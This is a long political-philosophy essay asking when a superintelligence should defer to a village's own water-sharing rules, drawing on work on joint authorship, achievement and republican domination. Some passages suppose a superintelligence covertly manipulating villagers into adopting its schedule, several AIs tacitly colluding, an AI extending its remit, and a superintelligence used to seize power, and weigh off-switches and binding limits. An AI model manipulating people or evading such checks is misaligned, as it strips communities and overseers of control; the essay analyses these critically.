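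Lovett and Zuehl agree with Estlund about the big agent, so they place joint intentions in the minds of individual members. But they don't answer his main point. He contrasts a vote on what to call a street, which need not give anyone power over anyone else, with a vote on speed limits, which the law will enforce. A vote on water turns is like the vote on speed limits. A farmer can be an author of the rotation while 99 other households have power over her, just as the clarinettist is an author of the song but has to follow the drummer. So joint authorship may be a real good, but it doesn't free people from the power of others.

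Estlund thinks a person's claim to a vote is far weaker than her claim to run her own life, because voters exercise power over others. He adds that even the right to run one's own life has limits, since adults overrule young children, who are not competent, to prevent serious mistakes. A large enough gap in competence might also override the right to an equal vote, and the gap between any villager and a superintelligence would be enormous. But Estlund doubts that only the gap matters. People above some threshold of competence may keep their right to decide even when somebody else would decide much better. Villagers who have doubled their harvest by working out a rotation are surely above any reasonable threshold for running a canal.

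Estlund's reading of Jean-Jacques Rousseau shows why Lovett and Zuehl insist that people's intentions must cause the rule. Rousseau held that citizens who obey the "general will" obey only themselves, because it is part of what each of them wills. On Estlund's reading, voting matters only as the most reliable way to find out what the general will is. An oracle might find it out too, and people who obeyed it would be just as free. If a superintelligence took the oracle's place, Rousseau's theory would become an argument for imposing the superintelligence's schedule, as would any theory on which people govern themselves when the rules match their will. Lovett and Zuehl avoid this result by requiring the villagers' will to cause the rule.

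### Whether a way of deciding can matter apart from its results

Arneson (2019) holds in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* that any political regime is a tool, and that we should judge it entirely by how its consequences compare with those of the alternatives.

To illustrate his view that people have no right to a say as such, Arneson imagines five strangers in danger high on a mountain who have to rope themselves together. Three are experienced mountaineers. The other two know nothing about mountains but demand an equal vote on the route because it affects all five equally. Arneson sides with the mountaineers, even when they use their greater strength to get their way. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in decisions when this makes the decisions worse and does serious, avoidable harm to others. His verdict stays the same when he lowers the stakes to broken bones or an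 extra night in the cold, and later when he stretches the descent over a lifetime. He calls the example an illustration rather than an argument.

Arneson's example supports the superintelligence less than it seems to. The superintelligence would be a better guide than any mountaineer, but it wouldn't suffer from the households' bad decisions, as the guides do when the novices choose a bad route. Arneson says he isn't defending paternalism, and he supposes that the novices may go off on their own if this does the others no harm. If all 100 households voted for the rotation and nobody else had to live with it, overruling them would be purely for their own good, and the example wouldn't support that. It gives more support to a farmer who voted for the schedule and goes without 20 sacks a year because her neighbours didn't.

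Arneson's view also leaves room for joint authorship, despite the word "tool". He leaves open which results matter, and he considers counting equal relations between citizens among them. Someone could count joint authorship too, and a superintelligence would then weigh it against the sacks. The superintelligence could still be justified in taking over one village's canal if that somehow allowed ten other villages to author more of their own rules. (Arneson similarly concludes that, in some circumstances, a leader with enormous power might do the most to make everyone else equal.) A person who thinks the villagers are entitled to make their own rule would reject that trade.

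The example of the mountaineers therefore shows at most that having a say in the route matters less than avoiding a broken leg. It can't prove that a way of deciding has no value of its own.

### A people's record of moral achievement

Epistocracy is rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to it don't apply when the ruler is an AI that decides better than any humans, alone or together. His own objection is that every form of epistocracy denies peoples, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement.

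A village might add to such a record in a drought. The farmers at the head of the canal could take all the water they need, but the meeting agrees that everyone will take less so that the fields at the far end survive. If the superintelligence had ordered the same cuts, the fields would still have survived, but the village could have been proud only of its obedience. Individual villagers could still do admirable things, such as giving grain to a neighbour.

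Whether this is a serious loss depends on what an achievement is. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines it as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in a product. The product need not be valuable in itself. Climbing Everest is a great achievement even though being at the top has no value, while getting there by helicopter is hardly an achievement. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying his shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm. Someone who has no idea what he is doing can't achieve anything, but an achievement can involve luck, as the development of penicillin did.

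Bradford argues that achievement is valuable because it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities. Difficult work exercises the will, and competent work exercises reason. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the two are worth more together than apart, so digging a ditch and then doing a crossword would not have the same value. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that this account relies too heavily on effort, and proposes that an achievement may fully exercise any of a range of human capacities. This proposal fits a village meeting better, since sympathy and a sense of fairness may contribute as much to a good water rule as hard work does.

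Bradford's examples are mostly of individuals, and a village has no will to exercise. Estlund's doubt about big agents also applies here, because even if a people could achieve something, it isn't clear what its members would gain. Joint authorship suggests an answer that doesn't require the village to have a mind. The cuts in the drought are the villagers' achievement if they did something difficult, did it competently, and thereby carried out an intention they shared.

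### When a better result is there for the asking

An achievement can keep some of its worth even when there was an easier way to get a better result. Bradford points out that people bake their own bread and brew their own beer even when better versions are easy to get. They do this in their leisure time, which she takes as a sign that they find difficult activities worthwhile for their own sake. Likewise, working out a rotation would still be difficult and competently done even if the designed schedule were available.

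But some of an achievement's worth may come from what it produces, and the village does lose some of that worth. Before the superintelligence arrived, the villagers could be proud of feeding their children as well as of solving a hard problem. Now the same work leaves them with 20 fewer sacks than they could have had by asking the superintelligence.

Bradford considers a similar difficulty about laundry. Washing clothes with a washboard is hard work, but hardly anyone has a reason to do it, partly because there are more valuable achievements to pursue. A superintelligence could likewise offer to run the canal so that the villagers can spend their evenings putting on an opera.

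Donahue could reply that an opera isn't a moral achievement. But suppose the designed schedule would save more of the tail fields in a drought than the villagers' own cuts, and the villagers refuse it so that the credit will be theirs. Letting their neighbours' crops die for the sake of credit would undermine their moral achievement. Arneson imagines a boat full of refugees sinking near a beach, where only the sunbathers with lifeguard training can organise a rescue that will save everyone. He thinks the other sunbathers have a duty to obey them. A sunbather who insisted on his own rescue plan because he wanted to achieve something would disgrace himself.

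This problem has a limited solution that doesn't require the villagers to care about their record. They may keep the rotation because they think it is the fairest way to share water, while the superintelligence, which knows a fairer way, holds back to give them a chance to achieve something. Parents do this when they watch a child struggle with a puzzle they could solve at once, though no decent parent would do it with lives at stake.

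The value of achievement is also a poor reason to preserve old routines. Bradford says that learning to drive is an achievement but driving on an ordinary day is not. By the same reasoning, maintaining a rotation that has run smoothly for fifty years is not an achievement either. Donahue's argument is therefore strongest when a village faces something new and hard, such as its first serious drought. The argument from joint authorship also covers routine tasks, because people can share an intention to do something easy.

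### Who pays for the achievement

Bradford accepts that obligations to other people often outweigh the value of achievement. Climbers may risk their own lives for a summit, but they have no right to force porters to come with them. Farmers who want to keep making the rules may likewise be asking their neighbours to give up grain they would rather have.

The farmers who want to keep the rotation could compensate the others for their loss, but perhaps not in full. Suppose each majority household would give up as many as 25 sacks a year to go on making the village's rules, while minority households care only about grain. Every household loses 20 sacks a year by keeping the rotation, so each majority household still comes out ahead by the equivalent of 5 sacks. The 60 majority households can therefore spare 300 sacks between them, but the other 40 would need 800 to make up their loss. The majority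 could fully compensate the minority only if it included at least 80 of the 100 households, since 80 × 5 = 20 × 20.

A bare majority would thus be reducing other people's harvests, as well as its own, for the sake of its achievement. That isn't always wrong. Towns make everyone pay for festivals and war memorials, and most people who voted against them put up with it, especially if they win other votes. It is harder to defend when the same households lose every vote, and harder still when children don't get enough to eat, since they had no vote.

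### Four test cases

Joint authorship and achievement usually go together, but a few hypothetical cases separate them. In one, the superintelligence correctly predicts which rotation the village would settle on after three more years of argument and imposes it now, so everyone gets the same turns they would have had.

Lovett and Zuehl call hypothetical connections of this kind "immaterial" in their discussion of lottocracy, a system in which citizens picked by lot make the laws. Its defenders might say that the other citizens would have voted the same way if they had been in the chamber. Lovett and Zuehl reply that a policy expresses people's actual will only if their will helped to cause it. The villagers therefore did not author the imposed rotation. It isn't their achievement either, since they did nothing difficult to get it. Someone who counts only effects such as the harvest will find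 no loss, and may see a gain because the village avoided three years of meetings.

The farmer's loss, if there is one, is like the loss a person feels when a friend correctly fills in the rest of her crossword. It is annoying, but few people would do much to prevent it. The farmer has probably lost more, because a rule that governs his working year matters more than a crossword, but we can't tell from this case how much more.

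In another case, the villagers' grandparents made the rotation. If the villagers have no power to change it, they live under the dead hand of the past and are not its authors. If they can change it, they may make it their own, as spouses do with conventional ideas about marriage. What matters is that a shared intention of theirs keeps the rule going, and that they could have agreed on something else. Villagers who have never thought about the rule are a doubtful case, since habit may be doing most of the work. (In the experiment on inherited institutions, too, one generation's vote for a fine brought no extra cooperation from the next.)

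Shared achievement is harder to renew than joint authorship. The grandparents did the difficult part, and their grandchildren can't do it again by voting at a meeting. Donahue might still count the grandparents' achievement in the village's favour, because he is concerned with peoples, and a people outlives its members. But a superintelligence that took over the canal today would leave that achievement intact and only stop the village from adding to it.

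Joint authorship offers less to members who are outvoted. If a farmer argued for the designed schedule and lost, Lovett and Zuehl accept that she is not an author of the decision to keep the rotation, and they think it plausible that losers enjoy less self-government than winners. But they add that rules build up over time, so she may be an author of others that the village adopted when she was on the winning side. They also argue that people who disagree about details can agree about a policy's general character. Britons who argue over whether the National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion may all intend that it should exist. Similarly, the farmer may be an author of the village's practices of sharing water and settling disputes by vote. Still, if the vote was 51 to 49, the superintelligence would be protecting authorship of this particular decision for just over half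 the village.

Lovett and Zuehl may be too hard on people who lose a vote. The rotation works partly because this farmer waits her turn. If she now wants it to succeed, and is free to campaign against it next May, she seems to share the intention to keep the rule going, although she didn't share the intention to adopt it. She can certainly share in the achievement, just as a climber who argued for a different ridge can share in reaching the summit.

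Finally, suppose the superintelligence wants the villagers to adopt its schedule and believe that they thought of it. For a year, without ever mentioning the schedule, it quietly influences which articles each farmer reads and who sits together at weddings, until somebody proposes the schedule at the May meeting and everyone votes for it. The harvest rises to 100 sacks, and the villagers are proud of themselves.

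On Lovett and Zuehl's account, the villagers are poorly placed to be authors because someone has manipulated them into their convictions. If the superintelligence instead left their minds alone and secretly adjusted the gates at night so that their own rotation seemed to work, they still might not be authors of its success. Lovett and Zuehl doubt that people's intentions are expressed when a third party constantly arranges the world to fulfil them. If authorship has value, it lies in a real connection between the villagers and their rule, which the feeling of having made the rule cannot replace.

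Whether the villagers have achieved anything depends on how much they worked out for themselves. If the superintelligence planned every turn in their debate, they are like a child who tries hard at chess but wins only because her father lets her. Suppose instead that it secretly talked them into wanting a fairer rule, then left them to work one out alone. They would have done something difficult well, but in pursuit of an aim it had planted in them. That looks like an achievement without full authorship. Advice given openly wouldn't bypass anyone's judgement, though it might leave the villagers less to achieve.

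### Why a village can be an author

Philosophers who write about self-government mostly have states in mind. Gregory's Kantian argument is about states too, because it concerns public law, which a football club does not make. Joint authorship is easier to recognise on a small scale. Lovett and Zuehl introduce it with the examples of a house, a marriage and a quartet, and have to defend extending it to a country of 300 million people.

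Lovett and Zuehl think it extends that far, but that smaller communities are often better placed to achieve it. Any disagreement within a village is also a disagreement within the country that contains it, and adding people tends to add disagreements. Where fewer people disagree, more of them can be authors of the same rule. Lovett and Zuehl also find it plausible that people in smaller communities are better informed and more likely to take part. Theories of joint intention usually require the members of a group to know that they share the intention, which is too much to ask of a nation, though farmers who can see one another's gates could come close.

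Members of an association can agree even more than villagers do, because they joined for a common purpose and can leave. But most associations govern less of their members' lives. The members of a chess club may be full authors of its rules without becoming noticeably more autonomous, while a water rule shapes a farmer's whole year. Joint authorship gives a superintelligence the most reason to defer when people largely agree about something that matters a great deal to them.

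This reasoning has an unattractive side. Lovett and Zuehl say it favours drawing boundaries around people who tend to agree. A homeowners' association could increase its members' authorship by keeping out anyone likely to object to its rules. But Lovett and Zuehl also count equality as a separate value, so they have grounds to criticise the association.

It is less clear how small a group Donahue's argument can cover. A village that has shared a canal for centuries might count as a people, but a homeowners' association hardly does. Small groups can still achieve moral things together, whether or not they count as a people. A fishing crew that agrees to throw back undersized fish in a bad year has done something hard and right.

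Only a village's own members share in the authorship of its rules. If its rotation leaves the river too low for the next village downstream, the people there had no part in the intention behind it, so to them the rotation is as much an imposed rule as any the superintelligence could write.

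## Whether self-government by permission is self-government

Suppose the superintelligence loses the vote and defers. The villagers go on meeting every May, arguing about turns and changing the rotation when they like. But they know that the superintelligence could replace all their rules in an afternoon, and that they run the canal only because it has decided to leave them alone.

Allen distinguishes two ways of spreading authority. In a decentralised system, a centre gives away some of its authority and can presumably take it back. Allen calls the polycentric systems that the Ostroms favoured "un-centralized" because they never had a centre that could give authority away.

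The village's authority is polycentric in origin. The meeting is much older than the superintelligence, so the superintelligence can't have lent it that authority, and leaving the authority in place doesn't count as lending it. But the superintelligence could take the authority away as easily as if it had lent it. Allen stresses that self-governance is an ongoing capacity, and the village's will last only as long as the superintelligence chooses not to interfere.

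### The doorkeeper

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which dates to ancient Rome, would say that the superintelligence dominates the villagers. They hold that one agent dominates another if it could interfere with the other's choices at will, even if it never does. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, pictures a person in front of several open doors, with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. She can go through whichever door she likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets her. A Roman slave with a kind master was in this position, and so is an employee whose boss can fire her whenever he wants.

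For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, or misleading someone about it. The superintelligence could seize the gates, fine farmers who kept to the rotation, or give the meeting a false forecast of the river. The villagers can't escape its power by learning to want only what it allows. Pettit borrows Isaiah Berlin's objection that if freedom meant only being able to do what one prefers, a prisoner could free himself by coming to like prison.

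The magazine Persuasion gives an example from the American colonies in the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a hated tax, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes as it wished. The colonists no longer had to pay the tax, but they were still subject to Parliament's will. A superintelligence that called the rotation a privilege would be repeating Parliament's mistake. If it accepted that the village had the right to govern the canal, it would still be able to intervene, but the villagers would at least have grounds for complaint if it did.

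In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligence that wishes people well. "The pets of kind owners are still pets", he writes, and concludes that a concern for freedom gives us strong reason not to build such an AI. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales also thinks that AI systems would plausibly dominate people in this sense if they were capable enough and controlled the economy and the armed forces. But he counts power over others as domination only when it is illegitimate. A basketball coach has a lot of power over players who have agreed to train under her, but she doesn't disempower them. The villagers could likewise agree to let the superintelligence watch over them, but unlike the players, who can leave the team, they may have no way to withdraw their agreement.

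Domination can change what people do even if nobody interferes. Suppose the superintelligence would tolerate any rule that yielded at least 70 sacks per household, but has never told the villagers so. They would like to try a simpler rotation that yields 75 sacks and leaves their evenings free, but they drop the idea because they are afraid of provoking a takeover. As a result, they live under a rule they didn't want, and they are less fully its joint authors than they appear to be.

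Even so, domination is a weaker argument for deference than it first seems. The superintelligence has the same power over the village whether it imposes its schedule or defers, so deferring doesn't end the domination. Pettit allows that freedom from actual interference matters when two arrangements are equal by republican standards, which gives the superintelligence some reason to leave the rotation alone. But his theory gives it a much stronger reason to give up the power to intervene.

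### How much the villagers should mind

Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) answers a rival theory by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks we mainly object to ranking below another person. Kolodny holds that a collective body such as a state can't be anyone's superior in this sense. The same would presumably be true of a superintelligence that wasn't a person, so the villagers could complain only about any people who controlled it. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, the stronger party can also undo the inferiority by refusing to use or endorse its power, which is roughly what a deferring superintelligence does. But the villagers who gave up their simpler rotation weren't worried about their rank. They would object to a computer that could take their canal even if, like almost everyone, they didn't mind one that was better than them at chess.

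Pettit doesn't think every power over a choice is equally serious. His main concern is with basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs and associating with others, and he assumes that if the domination of a group matters, it is because of the effect on its members. A power to rewrite a village's water rule affects much of a farmer's life, so it is much more alarming than a power to rewrite a chess club's rules, unless the latter comes with a power over every other club in the country.

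Some people may want a superintelligence to keep its power. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to God, whom many people would like to exist. He then imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy any alien civilisation that might become a rival. A friendly AI that can't act against human interests doesn't stop the attack, but one with the power to overrule people does. Luck prefers the second outcome and concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as we can be while something can still stop us when that is right.

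The same could happen in the village. If the meeting voted to cut off an unpopular family's water, the family would be glad of a superintelligence that could open their gate. But Luck accepts that the power to do this reduces freedom, and argues only that the loss can be worth it. Preventing an atrocity is a much better reason for keeping such a power than adding 20 sacks to a harvest. His argument also depends on the AI interfering only when it is right to, and he isn't confident that a real one would.

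### Reasons the villagers cannot follow

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether people could properly govern alongside a superintelligence even if a constitution limited its role and let humans overrule it. He applies six tests from political theory and AI safety research, and finds that the arrangement fails four however it is built. Better institutions might repair two of the failures. Rost thinks the other two, which concern domination and public reason, need new theory.

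The usual remedies for domination do not work when the power comes from a vast difference in ability. When a central bank has too much power, legislators can narrow its mandate or appoint someone else to run it, and they can do this sensibly because they can tell whether it is meeting its inflation target. Rewriting a superintelligence's mandate would not reduce the difference in ability between it and the people it governs. Rost adds that a right to overrule the superintelligence means little if people have no practical capacity to use it.

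Public reason is the requirement, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that those in power justify what they do with reasons citizens can assess. Rost separates two ways for an AI to fall short. Its reasoning may be opaque because nobody has the tools to inspect it, a problem engineers might fix. Or it may be incomprehensible, so that people couldn't follow it even if they could see every step. A patient citizen can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because the two of them think in much the same way. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, since an AI that reasoned only in ways humans could follow would lose its advantage over them.

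That seems too pessimistic about water rules. People can often check an answer they could never have found. The villagers might not understand how the superintelligence arrived at its schedule, but they could try it on a few fields for a season and measure the harvest. Rost considers judging an AI by its record, but objects that the AI could change the circumstances and influence the measures people used to judge it. This worry is more serious when a decision's effects are hard to measure. If the superintelligence said it would stop deferring because the rotation would damage the village's trust thirty years from now, the villagers would have little evidence except its word.

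### What it would take to give up the power

Domination comes in degrees. Pettit says the degree depends partly on how easily and safely one agent can interfere with another, so a measure that made intervention slow, burdensome or easy to resist would help the villagers even if intervention remained possible.

If the superintelligence promises never to interfere with the village's rules but can break that promise, the villagers still depend on its good character. Pettit makes a similar point about officials, whose power is less dominating when a constitution limits it than when they merely choose to limit it themselves. Sparrow thinks people would be free under a friendly AI only if it were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

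A promise that can't be broken has a different drawback. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay about artificial superintelligence on an online forum, considers an AI built to protect democracy against everyone, including its owners. Such an AI would have to resist attempts to change it, so nobody could correct a mistake in its design. The danger may be smaller if the promise is only to leave canals alone, because an AI with a faulty prohibition does less damage than one with a faulty mission. But somebody would have to define what counts as part of the canal, which is difficult because it takes water from a river that other villages also use. Rost notes that complex problems rarely fit inside clean boundaries, and that an AI able to see how they connect has a reason to extend its remit.

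It would be better to let the villagers decide when the superintelligence intervenes. It would be unable to act unless their meeting invited it, and would have to stop when the meeting told it to. The villagers could then correct a mistake without waiting for the superintelligence to agree that it was one. For this to work, the superintelligence must be unable to bypass these limits. The invitation must also be the villagers' own idea, because a superintelligence that wanted to intervene could probably talk them into inviting it.

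Dividing authority among several AIs might work if none of them could override the village alone. Kolodny objects to Pettit's theory that any set of people might join forces against someone, so everybody is always dominated by some possible group. Pettit replies that an agent dominates you if it can interfere with you now, whereas the possibility that such an agent might form is only a risk, to be taken as seriously as it is likely. By this reasoning, if each AI would stop the others from seizing the canal, the villagers would no longer be dominated, but they would still face the risk that the AIs might join forces.

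Whether they had really done so would depend on what the AIs expected of each other. Pettit imagines someone walking into a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the rest would back him up. They dominate the newcomer before anyone speaks. Several AIs with similar training, each confident of the others' support, could dominate the village in the same way.

Bales suggests that AIs that cared about people might set up institutions to limit what any one of them could do to humans. These institutions would make the villagers safer, but in the way peasants are safer when their lords watch one another. To have authority of its own, the village would need to be able to bring a complaint against an AI and have people, as well as other AIs, decide it. That would bring the system closer to what Allen means by polycentric, because the village would be one of the centres.

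A power to switch off or dismiss the superintelligence would give humans the final check. Sparrow compares it to citizens' power to overthrow a government. To use this power, people would need to notice that something was wrong, agree on it, and act before the superintelligence could stop them, and its abilities would make all of this difficult. They would also have to be able to do without its other services. If the same superintelligence ran the hospital and warned of floods, no sensible village would turn it off over a water rule. The villagers would need to be able to dismiss it from running the canal while keeping it at the hospital.

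It also matters who holds the switch. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which the head of an American government project to build a superintelligence decides to seize power. Neither the president nor Congress could do much to stop this, because the superintelligence could defeat the army. If a few officials can direct the superintelligence, the village lives by their permission instead of the AI's. A switch that only turns it off is safer, since whoever holds it can't use the superintelligence to run other people's canals. Pettit makes a similar distinction when he argues that citizens can keep a government in check without dominating one another. They act together on a few set plans, as a team of lifeguards does, so they lack the power of a council that can decide to do anything.

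The check needn't prevent every unwelcome intervention. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test", which a government passes if people who dislike a decision have good reason to think it was bad luck under a fair system and not the work of a hostile or indifferent will. Many villages might together write rules for when the superintelligence may intervene and have a human court apply them. A village that lost its case would still have had as much control over those rules as any other. This would work only if the superintelligence couldn't ignore the court, so all the difficulties of binding it remain.

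Finally, the superintelligence could aim to make itself unnecessary. It would regard the villagers' dependence on it as a failure, help them learn to manage their own affairs, and withdraw as they became able to. In Elinor Ostrom's research, commons that last tend to have clear boundaries, users who can change the rules, monitoring, and penalties that start small. The superintelligence could look for these features, which are easier to observe than the villagers' public spirit, and step back once enough communities had them to keep going without its help.

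Gradual withdrawal suits a community whose institutions have collapsed. The invented village already has a working rotation and a meeting that settles disputes, so on these criteria the superintelligence should not have intervened at all. It could justify staying only by raising the standard, and if it waited for the villagers to govern as well as it could, it would never leave. Colonial governments used to say that their subjects weren't ready to rule themselves, and were slow to conclude that they had become ready. Somebody other than the superintelligence should therefore decide when it should withdraw.

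Withdrawal must also remove the power, not just leave it unused. Rost cites Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. He ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once, though he could have stayed for six months. Rost thinks the office worked because dictators were not far more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected them to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. A superintelligence that had withdrawn could return at any time. To prevent that, the villagers would also need one of the other safeguards.

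### If the superintelligence would come to the rescue

The villagers may also wonder how much their decisions matter. If they expect the superintelligence to save them from any serious mistake, their meetings could start to feel like a training exercise.

If the villagers were never rescued, they would suffer the full consequences of their mistakes, and nobody could say they were only practising. But a superintelligence that cared about them would have to watch children starve when it could easily feed them. The villagers would probably expect it to give in, so it could convince them otherwise only by making itself unable to help. A binding commitment to withhold food is very hard to justify, even though there is some case for a binding commitment not to replace the villagers' rules.

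A guaranteed rescue can take two forms, which affect self-government differently. The superintelligence might replace any rule that was about to cause a disaster. The villagers would then be governing themselves by permission, because their decisions would stand only when the superintelligence didn't think them serious mistakes. Or it might leave the rule alone and deliver grain when the harvest failed. The villagers would still make the rule, live under it, see what was wrong with it and decide for themselves whether to change it.

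How much would still be at stake depends on how much grain it delivered. Suppose it guaranteed every household 40 sacks a year, the amount they had before there was any rule. The choice between a rotation that yields 60 sacks and one that yields 80 would matter as much as before. Few people would say that a town has stopped governing itself because the national government would send help after a flood. But if it topped up every harvest to 100 sacks, the choice of rotation wouldn't affect how much anyone ate, though farmers might still care about who had to water at night.

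The villagers should be able to refuse the grain. According to Pettit, an offer adds to people's options if they can turn it down, but otherwise reduces their freedom as a penalty would, however welcome it is. If help came only on request, a village could choose to get through a bad year by its own efforts, perhaps by sharing out what it had stored.

If only the meeting can request rescue, a proud majority with full barns might decline help while their poorest neighbours go hungry. Each household should therefore be able to ask for itself, even though some families might then stop lending grain to others and leave that to the superintelligence. The terms of rescue also need to be settled in advance. Pettit argues that the law should provide for people who are hungry or homeless, because they might otherwise have to accept whatever a benefactor or an exploiter offered them. A starving village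 that had to ask the superintelligence for a favour would be in no position to refuse its water schedule. If the villagers had a right to the grain, with no conditions about water, they could take it and keep their own rotation.

People can still be tempted to take risks if they can depend on a rescue, whether it is guaranteed or given on request. Suppose the village could replace its rotation, which reliably yields 80 sacks, with a riskier one that yields 88 in nine years out of ten and nothing in the tenth. The riskier rotation averages 79.2 sacks and brings a famine every decade, so without a rescue the villagers have no reason to want it. If the superintelligence supplies 40 sacks in the bad year, the average rises to 83.2 and the riskier rotation looks attractive. The superintelligence could avoid this by lending the grain and having each household return it from later harvests. The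 average would fall back to 79.2 sacks, and the villagers would have reason to keep the safer rotation, knowing that they would eat if it failed.

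## How much worse a local rule may be before deference should end

A loan of grain can get a village through one bad harvest, but it is a poor remedy for a rule that does serious harm every year. The superintelligence also has to decide how much harm it can allow. On a weighing view, it defers as long as the value of self-rule is greater than the loss the local rule causes. On a threshold view, it defers until somebody falls below a minimum, such as enough food to live on. On a jurisdiction view, the decision belongs to the community however large the loss, and the only limit is other people's rights.

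Four versions of the invented village show the differences. In all of them, every household obeys whichever rule is in force, and the average household would give up 25 of the designed schedule's 100 sacks to keep making its own rules.

- The rotation gives every household 80 sacks, so each loses 20.
- The average is still 80 sacks, but ten households get 30 and the other ninety get about 85.6. A household needs 35 to live.
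- The rotation gives every household 80 sacks but takes so much water that a village of 50 households downstream harvests 40 sacks each instead of 80.
- The village's flood rule, which settles who watches the river and when to open the sluices, costs two more lives a year, on average, than the designed one would.

| | Weighing | Threshold | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 20 sacks | Defer | Defer | Defer |
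| Ten households get 30 sacks | Step in | Step in | Depends on members' rights |
| Harvest halves downstream | Step in | Defer | Step in |
| Two more deaths a year | Step in | Depends on whether the minimum covers risk | Defer only for those who accept the risk |

### Putting grain and self-rule on one scale

People settle most conflicts between things they value by weighing them against each other. A family that moves to a poorer town to be near the grandparents values being near them more than the lost income, but it would not move if the pay cut were large enough. It would be odd if self-rule were the one good that nobody could trade. If every household loses 20 sacks under the local rule but values self-rule at 25 sacks, the superintelligence should defer.

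Counting plain sacks would give the same answer for the unequal rotation, because the village as a whole loses 2,000 sacks either way. Economists avoid this by giving a gain more weight the poorer the person who receives it. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, use a standard formula of this kind to value welfare payments in Indonesia. Applied to the village, it is

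welfare = −1 / (2 × sacks²)

A sack is then worth about 23 times as much to a household with 30 sacks as to one with 85.6. Self-rule is worth about 1.4 times the village's loss when everyone gets 80 sacks, but only about 0.6 times the loss when ten households go hungry.

The same formula can also give a terrible answer. If the ten hungry households lived in a town of 1,000 households, with the average still 80 sacks, they would be just as hungry, but ten times as many households would value governing themselves. The total value of self-rule would then exceed the total loss, including hunger, by about a fifth, so the superintelligence would let those ten starve because the town was larger. Giving hunger more weight only means the town has to be larger still before this happens.

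### A minimum for everyone

With a fixed minimum, no number of contented neighbours can make up for a family that doesn't have enough to eat. The best argument for a minimum is that self-government depends on it. Starving people can't take much part in meetings, and they can't safely vote against anyone they may have to beg from. Above the minimum, villagers are free to be poorer than they need to be, as monks and many smallholders are. If the superintelligence also publishes the minimum, villagers needn't give up a simpler rotation for fear of provoking a takeover.

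In the unequal village, the ten households need 5 more sacks each to reach the minimum, or 50 in all. The other ninety could supply them by giving up a little over half a sack each. Hunger therefore justifies the superintelligence in securing those 50 sacks, but not in taking over the canal to gain 2,000.

A minimum of 35 sacks per household works badly when households are just above it. Suppose a rotation yields 36 sacks for every household and the designed schedule would yield 100. The superintelligence defers because nobody is below 35, although every household gets 64 fewer sacks than it could and is one poor harvest away from hunger. The superintelligence would have to step in if even one household had 34 sacks.

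Raising the minimum to 60 would deal with this example, but raising it to 85 would rule out the rotation that gives everyone 80. Whoever sets the minimum therefore also decides how far communities can govern themselves. That is a reason to tie the minimum to something like bodily needs, and to let many communities agree on it rather than leave it to the superintelligence.

### A decision that belongs to the village

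A competent adult may refuse an operation that would save her life, and being right about the danger doesn't entitle her surgeon to operate. If she could refuse only when refusing did little harm, the decision would really be the surgeon's. Similarly, if a village can keep its rotation only while the superintelligence finds the harm acceptable, the village governs itself only with the superintelligence's permission. This is the strongest argument for the jurisdiction view.

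An American court case shows the harm that can follow from such a view. The Santa Clara Pueblo is a tribe in New Mexico that has existed for more than 600 years. In 1939, it adopted a rule that admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man two years later. Their children grew up on the reservation but had no right to vote in tribal elections, inherit her home, or stay on the reservation after her death.

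Martinez tried to persuade the tribe to change the rule, and when that failed, she and her daughter sued. The trial court left the decision to the people of Santa Clara, partly "because they must live with the decision every day". An appeals court disagreed. It thought the discrimination was unjustified because the rule was too recent and too poor a guide to who was culturally Santa Claran.

In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts couldn't hear the suit at all. Congress had required tribes to give everyone the equal protection of their laws, but it had left enforcement to the tribes' own institutions, except when someone was challenging their detention. The Court did not rule on whether the membership rule was fair, only on who could decide that. (It also said that Congress could limit or abolish the tribes' powers, so the tribe's jurisdiction was not secure.)

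Members of the tribe voted overwhelmingly to change the rule in 2012, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012). A defender of jurisdiction can say that the tribe corrected its own mistake, and that the new policy is more its own than a court order would have been. But the vote came 34 years after the judgment, in the year that a child born to Martinez a year after her wedding would have turned 70.

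The Court's restraint is also easier to defend than a superintelligence's would be. The United States had a long record of mistreating tribes, and the Court thought tribal institutions might understand tribal customs better than federal judges did. Neither reason applies in a hard case, where the superintelligence is well-meaning and understands the village's customs perfectly.

The comparison with a patient fails when a decision binds people who opposed it, because the patient risks her own life, while ninety households that keep the unequal rotation risk the lives of the other ten. If only outsiders' rights limit the village's authority, the village would be allowed to starve its own members. It is much more plausible that members have rights against one another too, since nobody gives up a claim to enough food by belonging to a village. The superintelligence could then secure the 50 sacks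 under either the jurisdiction view or the threshold view. The two views would still differ over a village whose adults had all agreed to live on 34 sacks.

### The village downstream

Harm to the lower village is the easiest case for the jurisdiction view, because the upper village has authority over its own canal but not over the whole river. Deferring to the upper village would also mean overriding the lower one, which may have an excellent rotation for sharing water but receive none.

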